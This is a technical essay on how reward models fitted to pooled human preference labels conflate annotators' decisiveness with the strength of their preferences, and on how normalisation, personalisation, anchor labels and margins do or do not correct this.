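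The method solves the cap problem but not the decisiveness problem. In the example, it moves the gap from −0.50 to −0.96, further in favour of the decisive minority. This reduces the error if the minority's log-odds of 3 reflect a strong preference, but increases it if they reflect consistent choices based on a weak preference.

### Unanimity and bare majorities

When labels are anonymous, a 60% share for response a may reflect a slight preference that all annotators share or firm preferences that divide them 60–40. The fitted reward gap is 0.41 in both cases.

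We might still expect reward models to give a smaller gap to pairs on which real annotators split than to pairs on which they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* on two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

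The researchers then trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version used a single majority-vote label for each pair, and the other counted every annotator's label separately. The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the response it preferred.

| Dataset and labels | Pairs with agreement | Divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
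| MultiPref, majority vote | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 66.9% | 66.3% |
| HelpSteer2, majority vote | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 71.8% | 67.8% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident about pairs that divided annotators. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap could identify divided pairs. They measured how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than a pair that wasn't divided, where guessing would score 50%. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, even when they had trained on every label.

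The definitions may explain part of this result. A pair counted as divided only if someone felt strongly about it, while a pair could count as agreement even if everyone had only a slight preference. The responses in divided pairs may therefore have differed more. The groups were also small, with 127 agreement pairs and 178 divided pairs in the MultiPref test. Even so, a developer can't take a large reward gap as a sign that annotators agreed.

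The majority vote also made the models more confident. For MultiPref pairs with agreement, 78.6% corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.3, compared with 0.7 when every label counted separately. The gap also grows in the 60/40 example. If three members of the majority and two of the minority vote on each pair, a wins only 25.5% of the votes, and the fitted gap goes from −0.50 to −1.07. More voters would widen it further. The way a developer combines labels can therefore double a gap without any change in annotators' preferences or decisiveness.

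Zhang and colleagues examined samples of divided pairs and attributed over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or different readings of a vague prompt, rather than to carelessness. In these cases, it would be a mistake to treat the losing side's labels as noise around a common utility.

One remedy, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each response, described by a mean and a variance. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which half of the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The estimated share of variation in utility that came from the responses themselves was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but 53% for the two combined. This drop correctly reflected the conflicting standards in the pooled labels.

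The conflict also affected an ordinary reward model. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the pooled labels. This trade-off between the two standards resulted from the number of labels of each kind and how consistently they favoured one response, and nobody had chosen it.

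Disagreement between individual people was harder to detect. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the model from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 55% and 57% at identifying divided pairs, but its accuracy in predicting preferences fell by more than ten percentage points. A version by Zhang and colleagues, which also used the annotators' reported strength of preference, scored 62% and 58% without losing accuracy. Both models did better than guessing, but neither could reliably predict whether a particular pair would divide people.

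### From reward gaps to behaviour

The size of a reward gap determines how far training changes the language model. For the objective with a KL penalty, Liu and colleagues give the best policy as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y. For two responses, this means

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/λ).

The reward gap and λ appear in the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. The table applies the formula to the 60/40 example, with λ = 0.25 and a starting model that gives each response half the time.

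| Source of the reward | Reward gap, a minus b | Share of a after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels | −0.50 | 12% |
| Average of separately fitted rewards | −0.96 | 2.1% |
| Majority vote of five annotators | −1.07 | 1.4% |
| Pooled labels, if both groups had log-odds of size 1 | +0.19 | 68% |

A developer could correct the first three rows for overall size by changing λ. For example, the average of separate rewards with λ = 0.5 would lead to nearly the same policy as the pooled labels with λ = 0.25. No choice of λ would bring a above 50%, because λ can't change the sign of the gap.

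In practice, the same λ also applies to many prompts. Suppose everyone prefers a on two prompts, with log-odds of 3 on the first and 0.4 on the second. With λ = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a by about 160,000 on the first prompt and by 5 on the second. This is reasonable if people care more about the first prompt. But if its responses are only easier to compare, the policy changes most where judging is easiest, and raising λ to limit that change would leave the policy almost unchanged on the second prompt.

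A change in the ranking can also matter little when the rewards are close together. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equally large groups who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries and one strongly prefers short ones, with utilities of 4 for their favourite length, 1 for medium and 0 for the other extreme. The third group values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries have the higher average utility, but pooled training ranks medium first, which the paper calls the promotion of mediocrity. However, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either rival, so their fitted reward is only 0.013 higher. With λ = 0.25, training raises their odds against long summaries by just 5%. Training with average utility as the reward would have multiplied the odds of long summaries against medium ones by 3.8. In this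 example, the pooled reward's ranking matters less than how little the reward reflects the strong preferences on both sides.

Real training only approximates the best policy, and the result also depends on the starting model. If the starting model almost never gives a certain response, a high reward may not make that response common. Liu and colleagues note that the choice of λ can substantially affect the final behaviour.

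Best-of-n selection returns whichever of n finished responses the reward model ranks highest, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. Decisiveness still matters when it affects the ranking. In the 60/40 example, best-of-n selection returns b whenever at least one of the n responses is b. With n = 8 and a starting model that gives each response half of the time, selection returns a only 0.4% of the time, whether b leads by 0.05 or 0.50.

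### Why whitening doesn't restore equal influence

Training algorithms often whiten rewards, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the rewards at a convenient size and can make up for a reward model whose outputs are uniformly too large or too small. Whitening can't correct for the unequal influence of annotators, because it acts on the reward after the reward model has combined their preferences.

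Whitening divides a reward gap g by the standard deviation s, which is positive, so the order of the responses stays the same. In the 60/40 example, if half of the sampled responses are a, the whitened rewards are −1 for a and +1 for b. Any other gap in b's favor would give the same values, so whitening removes the size of b's lead but still gives the minority's preferred response the higher reward.

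When the algorithm whitens a batch of many prompts together, it divides all the reward gaps by the same number, so a prompt with a gap of 3 still has 7.5 times the gap of a prompt with 0.4. Whitening each prompt separately would remove this difference, but it would also give a trivial preference the same spread of rewards as an important one. It would still leave the order of responses within each prompt unchanged.

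The problem remains if the developer fits separate rewards and averages them. The majority contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the gap and the minority contributes −0.4 × 3 = −1.2. Whitening divides both contributions by s, so the minority still has five times the influence of the majority. The developer could change this ratio by rescaling each annotator's reward before averaging.

Even that is impossible with a single reward fitted to pooled labels, because the separate contributions no longer exist. A gap of −0.50 could come from the 60/40 population or from annotators who all favour b with log-odds of 0.50. Any formula that uses only the total reward must treat the two populations identically, even though most people in the first prefer a.

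## What do the proposed normalisation methods do?

Giving every annotator's rewards the same range, variance or length removes differences in decisiveness, but it also removes any real differences in how strongly annotators feel. Other proposed methods only reduce differences in decisiveness, make them look like differences in taste, or normalise something unrelated to annotators.

### Choosing units or changing the ranking

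Suppose a developer fits a separate reward r_k to each annotator's labels. Apart from an additive constant, r_k(a) equals β_k u_k(a). She then combines the annotators into a single reward,

R(a) = sum over k of r_k(a)/s_k,

where the normalisation rule supplies the positive divisors s_k.

If every annotator has the same divisor, the rule only scales all the gaps in R by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, and the developer can reverse the effect on training by adjusting λ. Making the rewards sum to zero is also harmless.

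If the rule uses different divisors for different annotators, it changes how much each annotator counts, which can change the ranking. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators favour a with log-odds of 0.4 and 40% favour b with log-odds of 3. Dividing everyone's rewards by 3 leaves b ahead, but dividing each annotator's rewards by the size of their own gap puts a ahead, by 0.6 to 0.4.

We can check whether a rule removes the effect of decisiveness by multiplying one annotator's fitted rewards by ten and applying the rule again. If her normalised rewards don't change, the rule has removed the effect of her decisiveness. But it would also have removed the effect of a tenfold increase in her utility gaps, and no rule that uses only the fitted rewards can remove the effect of decisiveness while keeping that of utility gaps.

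### Equal range, variance or length

The simplest rules calculate each annotator's divisor from that annotator's own rewards.

| Rule | Divisor s_k | What becomes equal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit range | Highest reward minus lowest reward | The gap between best and worst response |
| Unit variance | Standard deviation of the rewards | The typical distance from the average response |
| Unit length | Square root of the sum of squared feature weights | The length of the weight vector |

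Multiplying an annotator's rewards by ten also multiplies each of these divisors by ten, so all three rules remove decisiveness. To read the results as utilities in a common unit, we have to assume that the quantity in the last column is equal for everyone. With unit range, for example, we assume that the difference between the best and worst response matters equally to every annotator. There are ethical arguments for treating people this way even if the assumption is false, but we can't learn from the labels whether it is true.

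The rules can pick different winners. Suppose we have fitted these rewards for two annotators, Mia and Tom.

| Fitted reward | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For unit range, we divide each annotator's rewards by their range, which is 4 for Mia and 2 for Tom. Response a then gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.50 and response b gets 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, so a wins. For unit variance, we divide by the standard deviation instead, which is 1.65 for Mia and 0.71 for Tom. Response a then gets 3.85 and b gets 3.92, so b wins. Tom's standard deviation is a smaller share of his range (35%) than Mia's is of hers (41%), because two of his four rewards are in the middle. Unit variance therefore gives Tom slightly more influence than unit range does.

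Now add a fifth response, e, that nobody would choose. The table shows which of a and b comes first, and by how much.

| Responses | Unit range | Unit variance |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c and d | a by 0.05 | b by 0.08 |
| With e, worth −4 to Mia and 0 to Tom | b by 0.23 | b by 0.50 |
| With e, worth 0 to Mia and −2 to Tom | a by 0.30 | a by 0.65 |

In the second row, e doubles Mia's range, which halves the effect of her preference for a over b. In the third row, e does the same to Tom. Neither annotator has changed their mind about a or b, but an irrelevant bad response has reversed the result under each rule. If a developer calculates the divisors from a language model's own responses, the ranking could change during training just because the model stops producing bad ones.

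The range also depends on the number of responses. If an annotator's rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 3.1 standard deviations among 10 responses, 5.0 among 100 and 6.5 among 1,000. Under unit range, an annotator whose rewards we calculate for 1,000 responses would therefore count about half as much as one with 10. The standard deviation doesn't grow like this, so unit variance is safer when annotators have judged different numbers of responses, though it still requires the responses to be of similar kinds.

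Normalisation can also amplify noise from annotators who barely prefer anything. If someone chooses at random, her true log-odds are all zero, but a reward fitted to a limited number of labels will still vary a little by chance. If this variation spans 0.1, unit range multiplies it by ten and gives it the same weight as a firm preference. Adding a small constant to every divisor would prevent this, but decisiveness would then no longer cancel completely.

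Scaling weights to unit length works only when the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the result depends on the units of those features. Ana and Ben, from an earlier example, have weights of (2, 1) and (4, 4) on accuracy and brevity. Suppose one response is 1 point more accurate and another is 1.45 points briefer. If we scale both weight vectors to length 1 and add them, the briefer response wins by 0.07. If we first record brevity in units of ten points, the weights become (2, 10) and (4, 40), and the more accurate response wins by 0.01.

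We can avoid this by scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. If the features are also uncorrelated, the length of an annotator's weight vector equals the standard deviation of her rewards, so normalising to unit length is the same as normalising to unit variance. After this scaling, the result no longer depends on the units of the features, but it does depend on the choice of responses.

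### Rewards as choice probabilities

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead replace each reward with a probability. They train one reward model for many users. An encoder network converts a few of a user's labelled pairs into a vector z that represents her tastes, and the reward model scores each response using z. The method requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but no other information about her.

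The researchers found that the fitted rewards had vastly different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train a single policy for all users. They attribute this to the labels, which they say contain no information about scale. For example, they say rewards of 100 and 50 fit a preference exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows only that adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the fit.

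The scales may have varied so much because the simulated users were too consistent. In one of the main experiments, they preferred whichever position in a maze was closer to their goal. If they made no mistakes, the fitted gaps could grow without limit, as with linearly separable data.

The proposed solution, which the paper calls VPL-SPO, uses the reward

r̃(a, z) = average over b of σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)),

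where b runs over a sample of other responses. This is the probability that the user would prefer a to a randomly chosen alternative. In the control experiments the "responses" were states of a simulated robot, and the sample contained 1,000 of them.

An appendix compares this reward with the unscaled version and two other rules. One, which the paper calls batch norm, divides a user's rewards by their mean, and Poddar and colleagues describe the result as catastrophic. Dividing by the mean can fail because a negative mean reverses the ranking. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −0.7 have a mean of 0.1, so they become 10, 0 and −7. Subtracting 0.2 from each original reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, but it makes the mean −0.1, so the rewards become −8, 2 and 9, in the opposite order. The other rule, max norm, divides all rewards by the largest reward for any user. If that means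 one number for everyone, it only changes the units.

In the maze task, the choice-probability reward led to a higher success rate than the alternatives. In a task where a robot arm places a box in a user's preferred spot, max norm did about as well as the choice-probability reward, which the researchers attribute to the training data containing no poor attempts. Two household tasks didn't need scaling because the robot only had to pick the option with the highest reward for one user. On language data, the researchers measured how accurately the reward model predicted each user's choices. Scaling can't affect this accuracy because it preserves each user's ranking.

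These results are good evidence that rewards of similar size help one network learn to serve many users. They don't show that a reward of 0.8 means the same thing for two different people, because the experiments never added one user's reward to another's.

According to the paper, the scaling is consistent across users because the rewards are probabilities between 0 and 1. But rewards can have the same limits and still differ in scale. The table gives the rewards for users who value three responses at 0, 1 and 2 and differ only in β. Each response's reward is based on comparing it with the other two.

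| β | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The most decisive user has ten times the β of the least decisive but only 2.8 times the range, so choice probabilities reduce the effect of decisiveness without removing it. The reduction is large only among decisive users. When β is small, σ is close to a straight line, so the range is roughly proportional to β.

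The transformation also discards information contained in the choices. Suppose a user with a β of 5 values three responses at 0, 1 and 10. The second gap is nine times the first, and this ratio could be recovered from her log-odds. After the transformation, the two gaps are 0.49 and 0.50, so the new reward for a very decisive user is little more than a ranking.

If a developer added up these rewards, each response's total would be its expected number of wins across all users, divided by a constant. Ordinary training on pooled labels also ranks responses by expected wins, known as the Borda count, assuming that each user counts equally and all pairs are equally common. The combined ranking would therefore be the same as without separating the users, as the table shows for the 60/40 example.

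| Rule | Gap for a majority member | Gap for a minority member | Combined gap, a minus b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | +0.4 | −3 | −0.96 |
| Choice probabilities | +0.20 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Unit range | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |

b still wins with choice probabilities, as it did with pooled labels. When there are only two responses, unit-range normalisation gives every annotator a gap of the same size, so the result is always a majority vote.

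### Personal weights that sum to one

Many personalised reward models build each user's reward from a few shared components:

r_k(a) = w_k1 φ₁(a) + w_k2 φ₂(a) + …

The components φ might score qualities such as accuracy and brevity, and the weights describe how much user k cares about each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) requires every user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. An earlier method, LoRe, has the same constraint, according to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026).

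The constraint would be just a choice of units if the model also gave each user a β, but neither method does this. A user's log-odds for a pair are then a weighted average of the gaps between the responses on each component, so they can't exceed the largest gap. The model has no direct way to represent two users who make the same trade-off but differ in decisiveness.

Training accounts for the difference by distorting the weights. Suppose several users care three times as much about accuracy as about brevity, so their true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Half of their pairs differ by one point in accuracy and half by one point in brevity. If the components exactly fit a user with a β of 1, maximum likelihood gives the following weights.

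| User's β | Fitted weight on accuracy | Fitted weight on brevity | Apparent trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 46 to 1 |

The decisive user picks the more accurate response 95% of the time and the briefer one 73% of the time. The model moves nearly all of her weight to accuracy to get closer to the 95%, although this makes its prediction for brevity worse. She then appears to care about almost nothing but accuracy, while the hesitant user appears to care about both qualities nearly equally. Unlike the rescaling rules, this changes the trade-off between accuracy and brevity, so it can change which response the model recommends to a single user.

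When the model also learns the components, users' rewards can still differ in scale even though each user's weights must sum to one. Suppose that two of the components are φ₁ and φ₂ = −φ₁. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then has a reward of 0.8φ₁, and a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has a reward of 0.2φ₁. The first user's rewards are four times as large, although both pairs of weights sum to one. In this case the weights represent decisiveness, and it would be wrong to interpret them as a trade-off between two qualities.

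Eldagla and colleagues found results consistent with this in a simulated population where users often had opposite preferences. With one component, LoRe's constraint forces every user's weight to be one, so all users have the same reward, and LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly. Their own method, which allows weights of any size and sign, reached 89% with one component, and LoRe matched that with two.

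Without the constraint, the individual weights are no longer identifiable, because many combinations of components and weights produce the same rewards. Each user's overall reward is still identifiable, but it remains the product of her utility and her β. Eldagla and colleagues describe only these overall rewards, which avoids overinterpreting the weights.

They also tested whether personal weights helped on real data. In Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries, replacing each user's weights with the population's changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't show that the users were equally decisive, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward. If two users differed only in β, even tenfold, switching them both to shared weights would leave their accuracy unchanged. LoRe's published accuracies are also unreliable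 as a comparison, because Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers told them a bug in the released code had affected those figures.

Lee and colleagues do adjust how confident their model is about each user, but not by measuring her consistency. They calculate the probability that she prefers one response as

σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the weighted average of the gaps on the components and v is their weighted variance. A user who cares about only one component has a variance of zero, so the formula reduces to the ordinary one. Suppose instead that she cares equally about two components, with gaps of 5 and 1. Then m is 3 and v is 4, and the formula reduces her log-odds from 3 to 1.9.

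The formula is meant to give less weight to uncertain estimates during training. But it rates a user who cares about several qualities as less decisive than a user with a single concern and the same average gap, even if both pick the better response 95% of the time.

### Fitting the temperature separately

Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the method in *The Missing Coefficients*, keeps the constraint on the weights and adds a temperature τ for each user. The log-odds for a pair are

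(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)/τ,

where the d's describe how the two responses differ on each component. The labels determine the ratios w₁/τ, w₂/τ and so on. Since the weights sum to one, the sum of these ratios is 1/τ, and dividing each ratio by that sum gives the weights.

This corrects the distortion in the example above. The decisive user's ratios of 3 and 1 give a τ of 0.25 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The hesitant user's ratios of 0.3 and 0.1 give a τ of 2.5 and the same weights.

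Shen and colleagues prove that the labels identify both the weights and the temperature if the pairs differ in enough independent ways. The proof also relies on the constraint, because without it the weights and the temperature would have the usual scale ambiguity. Ana's fitted weights of (2, 1) sum to 3 and Ben's of (4, 4) sum to 8, so the method would estimate that Ben is about 2.7 times as decisive as Ana, compared with 2 and about 2.5 times under the earlier conventions. The temperature measures relative decisiveness only if every annotator's total concern is the same.

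The temperature also differs from 1/β because, before fitting, the method divides the differences between two responses by the largest of them. A pair that differs by 2 in accuracy and 1 in brevity becomes (1, 0.5), and so does a pair that differs by 0.2 and 0.1. This keeps the trade-off but discards the size of the gap. If users choose more consistently on easy pairs, two equally decisive users could get different temperatures because one of them received harder pairs.

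After this step, the weighted difference always lies between −1 and 1. With the temperature fixed at 1, the model can therefore only predict choice probabilities between 27% and 73%. This is a practical reason to fit the temperature, even for a developer who only wants the weights.

Shen and colleagues use the weights to merge language models that they trained on one quality each. They simulated users by giving language models descriptions of people with different preferences. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the users preferred the personalised merge to an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. The Bayesian version won only 28%, 45% and 43% of comparisons against a plain maximum-likelihood fit of the same choice model, so much of the benefit probably comes from the choice model rather than from the prior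 distributions that the Bayesian version adds.

These results test only the weights, because the merged model does not use the temperature. The temperatures would also be hard to interpret as measures of decisiveness. For the users simulated from descriptions, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and kept only the choices that agreed, which removes many of the inconsistent answers that a measure of decisiveness should count.

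Small datasets add to the difficulty, because 10 or 25 comparisons can't determine the weights of all 29 components in the summarisation task, and the rest depend on the prior. In simulations with datasets of these sizes, the method's 90% intervals for the ratios of weight to temperature contained the true values about 89% of the time. Intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the comparisons had added little information.

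### Normalising the size of training updates

Some methods with similar names don't normalise annotators' rewards at all. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, propose NormBT, which changes how much each pair of responses contributes to training. They start from the size of the update that a labelled pair causes in the last layer of the reward model:

[1 − σ(g)] × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

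where g is the current reward gap and h is the list of numbers with which the network represents a response. The first factor is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is large when the network represents the two responses very differently, whether or not the model has made a mistake.

Two versions of a program that differ by one faulty line may have almost the same representation. The model then learns little from the pair, although one program works and the other doesn't. NormBT corrects for this by multiplying the pair's loss by

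μ/‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

where μ is a running average of the distances in recent training data. A pair with half the average distance counts twice as much as it otherwise would, and a pair with twice the average distance counts half as much.

Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The largest gains, of 3 to 8 points, were on reasoning problems, where the pairs were closest together. Without the running average, one of the models scored 67.8% instead of 73.6%, below the 72.3% it achieved with the ordinary loss.

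This is useful evidence about training, but it has little to do with decisiveness. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change the distance between them, so NormBT gives both possible labels for a pair the same weight. If the reward model can fit every pair, the best reward gap is still the log-odds of the pooled choice probability, which is −0.50 in the 60/40 example.

If the reward model can't fit every pair, the extra weight on close pairs has the same effect as making them more common in the data. This could change each annotator's influence, but only according to what they label. A programmer who compares nearly identical programs would gain influence relative to an annotator who compares very different essays, even if the two were equally decisive.

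### Comparing rewards with a reference response

The log-sigmoid transformation addresses a different problem, which is that training may keep pursuing higher rewards after a response is already good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a good response as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. They replace the reward r(a) with

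ln σ(r(a) − r(reference)),

which is the logarithm of the probability that a beats the reference.

In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the exponential cancels this logarithm, so the new policy multiplies the starting probability of a by

P(a beats the reference)^(1/λ).

When λ is 1, this is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the response being good. A smaller λ favours responses that are more likely to be good.

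Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With the original rewards and λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10. With the transformed rewards, it multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model is unlikely to distinguish such responses reliably, so the smaller change is more sensible.

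The choice of reference matters a great deal. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. A small language model trained on these transformed rewards beat one trained on the original rewards at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate evaluators.

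Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse. The level of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so a fixed threshold of zero could be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

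The transformation also gives a way to combine several qualities. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log probability that the response is good in both respects. For example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality has the same total original reward as one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. After the transformation, training with λ = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

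None of this equalises decisiveness, because the difference r(a) − r(reference) still contains β. The transformation mainly limits how much a response gains by scoring far above the reference. Well below the reference, it is almost a straight line, so a bad response loses nearly as much as it would without the transformation.

We can see the consequence by applying the same formula to annotators instead of qualities, which Wang and colleagues don't do. Suppose ten people compare response a with a reference, and response b is exactly as good as the reference for all of them. Nine people think a is better by 1 unit of utility, and the tenth thinks it is worse by 1 unit. If everyone has a β of 0.5, a's total is higher by 1.7. If the tenth person has a β of 5, b's total is higher by 2.3, although nobody's utilities have changed. With the untransformed rewards, b would be ahead by only 0.5. The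 transformation gives the decisive objector more influence relative to the others because it shrinks their positive contributions to the total much more than the objector's negative one.

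## What further data would fix the scale?

We can separate an annotator's decisiveness from her utility gaps only if we already know the size of some difference in utility, such as the one between an acceptable response and an excellent one. To compare two annotators, we also have to assume that this difference is the same size for both. Several kinds of data can give us a reference difference for one person, but we can't learn from any of them whether it is the same size for someone else.

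### Quality thresholds

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* supplements comparisons with two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. In its model, the utility of response a follows a normal distribution with mean r(a) and standard deviation s(a), which I'll call the spread. The probability of choosing a over b is

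Φ([r(a) − r(b)]/√(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The paper's first proposition states that this probability stays the same if we add a constant to every mean, or if we multiply every mean and every spread by the same positive number. The second states that labels for two different thresholds remove both ambiguities.

To see why, let the thresholds be t₁ and t₂, with t₁ the lower one. Response a passes threshold t₁ with probability Φ([r(a) − t₁]/s(a)), and likewise for t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals these two probabilities, then

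r(a) − t₁ = s(a)z₁ and r(a) − t₂ = s(a)z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives t₂ − t₁ = s(a)(z₁ − z₂), and therefore

s(a) = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r(a) = t₁ + s(a)z₁.

Suppose "acceptable" is set at 0 and "excellent" at 1. An annotator calls response a acceptable 93.3% of the time and excellent 30.9% of the time, so z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −0.5. The spread for a is then 1/2 and its mean is 0.75. If she calls response b acceptable 69.1% of the time and excellent 6.7% of the time, its spread is also 1/2 and its mean is 0.25. She should therefore choose a over b 76% of the time.

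We chose to put the thresholds at 0 and 1, so the unit of utility is the distance between this annotator's two thresholds. A second annotator might give exactly the same labels but demand twice as much of an excellent response. In the first annotator's units, his gap and spread would both be 1, so he would care twice as much about the difference and be half as decisive. More labels wouldn't reveal this, because doubling an annotator's thresholds, means and spreads leaves all of his label probabilities unchanged.

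Strictness is less of a problem. If both of his thresholds are higher than hers by the same amount, the formula underestimates all of his means by that amount but still gets the gaps and spreads right. Strictness does distort the spread if we pool threshold labels from many people. Suppose everyone's spread is 0.5 and their strictness also varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled labels then imply a spread of 0.71, and the model predicts that people choose a over b 69% of the time. The true rate is 76%, because an annotator's strictness affects both responses equally and cancels in a comparison. A developer with both threshold labels and comparisons could look for this discrepancy.

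The experiments didn't test whether people share thresholds. Existing datasets lacked suitable labels, so the researchers scored each response with the reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each scorer used one scale throughout, and each response received one fixed pair of labels. The probabilities for a single response are therefore 0 or 1, and the formula above has no finite solution. The network has to estimate probabilities from similar responses, so its spread partly measures how hard the scorer's labels are to predict.

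The anchors improved the reward models. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 73.2% on RewardBench without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored 59.3%, slightly better than one of the anchored versions, which scored 58.2%. Part of the gain on RewardBench may come from learning a better judge's opinions, since Skywork scores 93.1% there and the models without anchors had no access to its labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8%, higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own 81.7%.

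None of these accuracies depend on the overall scale, because it doesn't affect the ranking of responses. The finding that best-of-n selection worked better when it penalised responses with a large spread doesn't depend on the scale either. Multiplying all means and spreads by ten wouldn't change which response has the highest mean minus a fixed multiple of the spread. The benefit must come from better estimates of how responses differ from one another, or from the extra information about quality.

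### Known margins

A label such as "much better" could also fix the scale if we knew how large a gap it stands for. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* assigns each strength of preference a margin in units of reward, by default 1, 2 or 3. Each comparison then has a score of

[r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin]/q,

where q is the noise scale for the prompt, corresponding to 1/β. Applying σ to the score gives the probability that the annotator perceives a difference larger than the margin.

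The paper proves that such scores determine q and all the compared reward gaps unless we can assign a number h to each response such that every margin equals h(chosen) − h(rejected). If we can, then multiplying q by any positive number x and replacing each reward r with xr + (1 − x)h leaves all the scores unchanged.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, with a preferred to b, b to c and a to c, each with a margin of 1. If the reward gaps are 3, 1 and 4 and q is 2, the scores, (gap − margin)/q, are 1, 0 and 1.5. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third gives −0.5. The gaps cancel in this sum because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two, but the margins don't cancel, so the result equals −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q. We can therefore infer that q is 2 and then recover the gaps.

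If the margin for a over c were 2, the margins would cancel as well, and gaps of 2, 1 and 3 with a q of 1 would give the same scores. If that margin were 1.9, the scale would be identifiable in theory, but an error of 0.025 in one score could double the estimate of q.

A single comparison gives one score, which is not enough to determine both the reward gap and q. With a margin of 1, a score of 1 could mean a gap of 2 and a q of 1, or a gap of 11 and a q of 10. Repeating the comparison with the same margin adds nothing. A second comparison of the same pair with a different margin would be enough, but only if the reward gap is the same both times. If one annotator calls a response "slightly better" and another calls it "much better", they may see different gaps.

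Preference datasets rarely contain prompts that meet the theorem's condition. In the paper's HelpSteer2 training data, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts have just one pair of responses, and none meet the condition. In HelpSteer3, 12 of 22,756 prompts do. Even for those 12, the labels give only the direction and strength of each preference, while the theorem assumes known scores.

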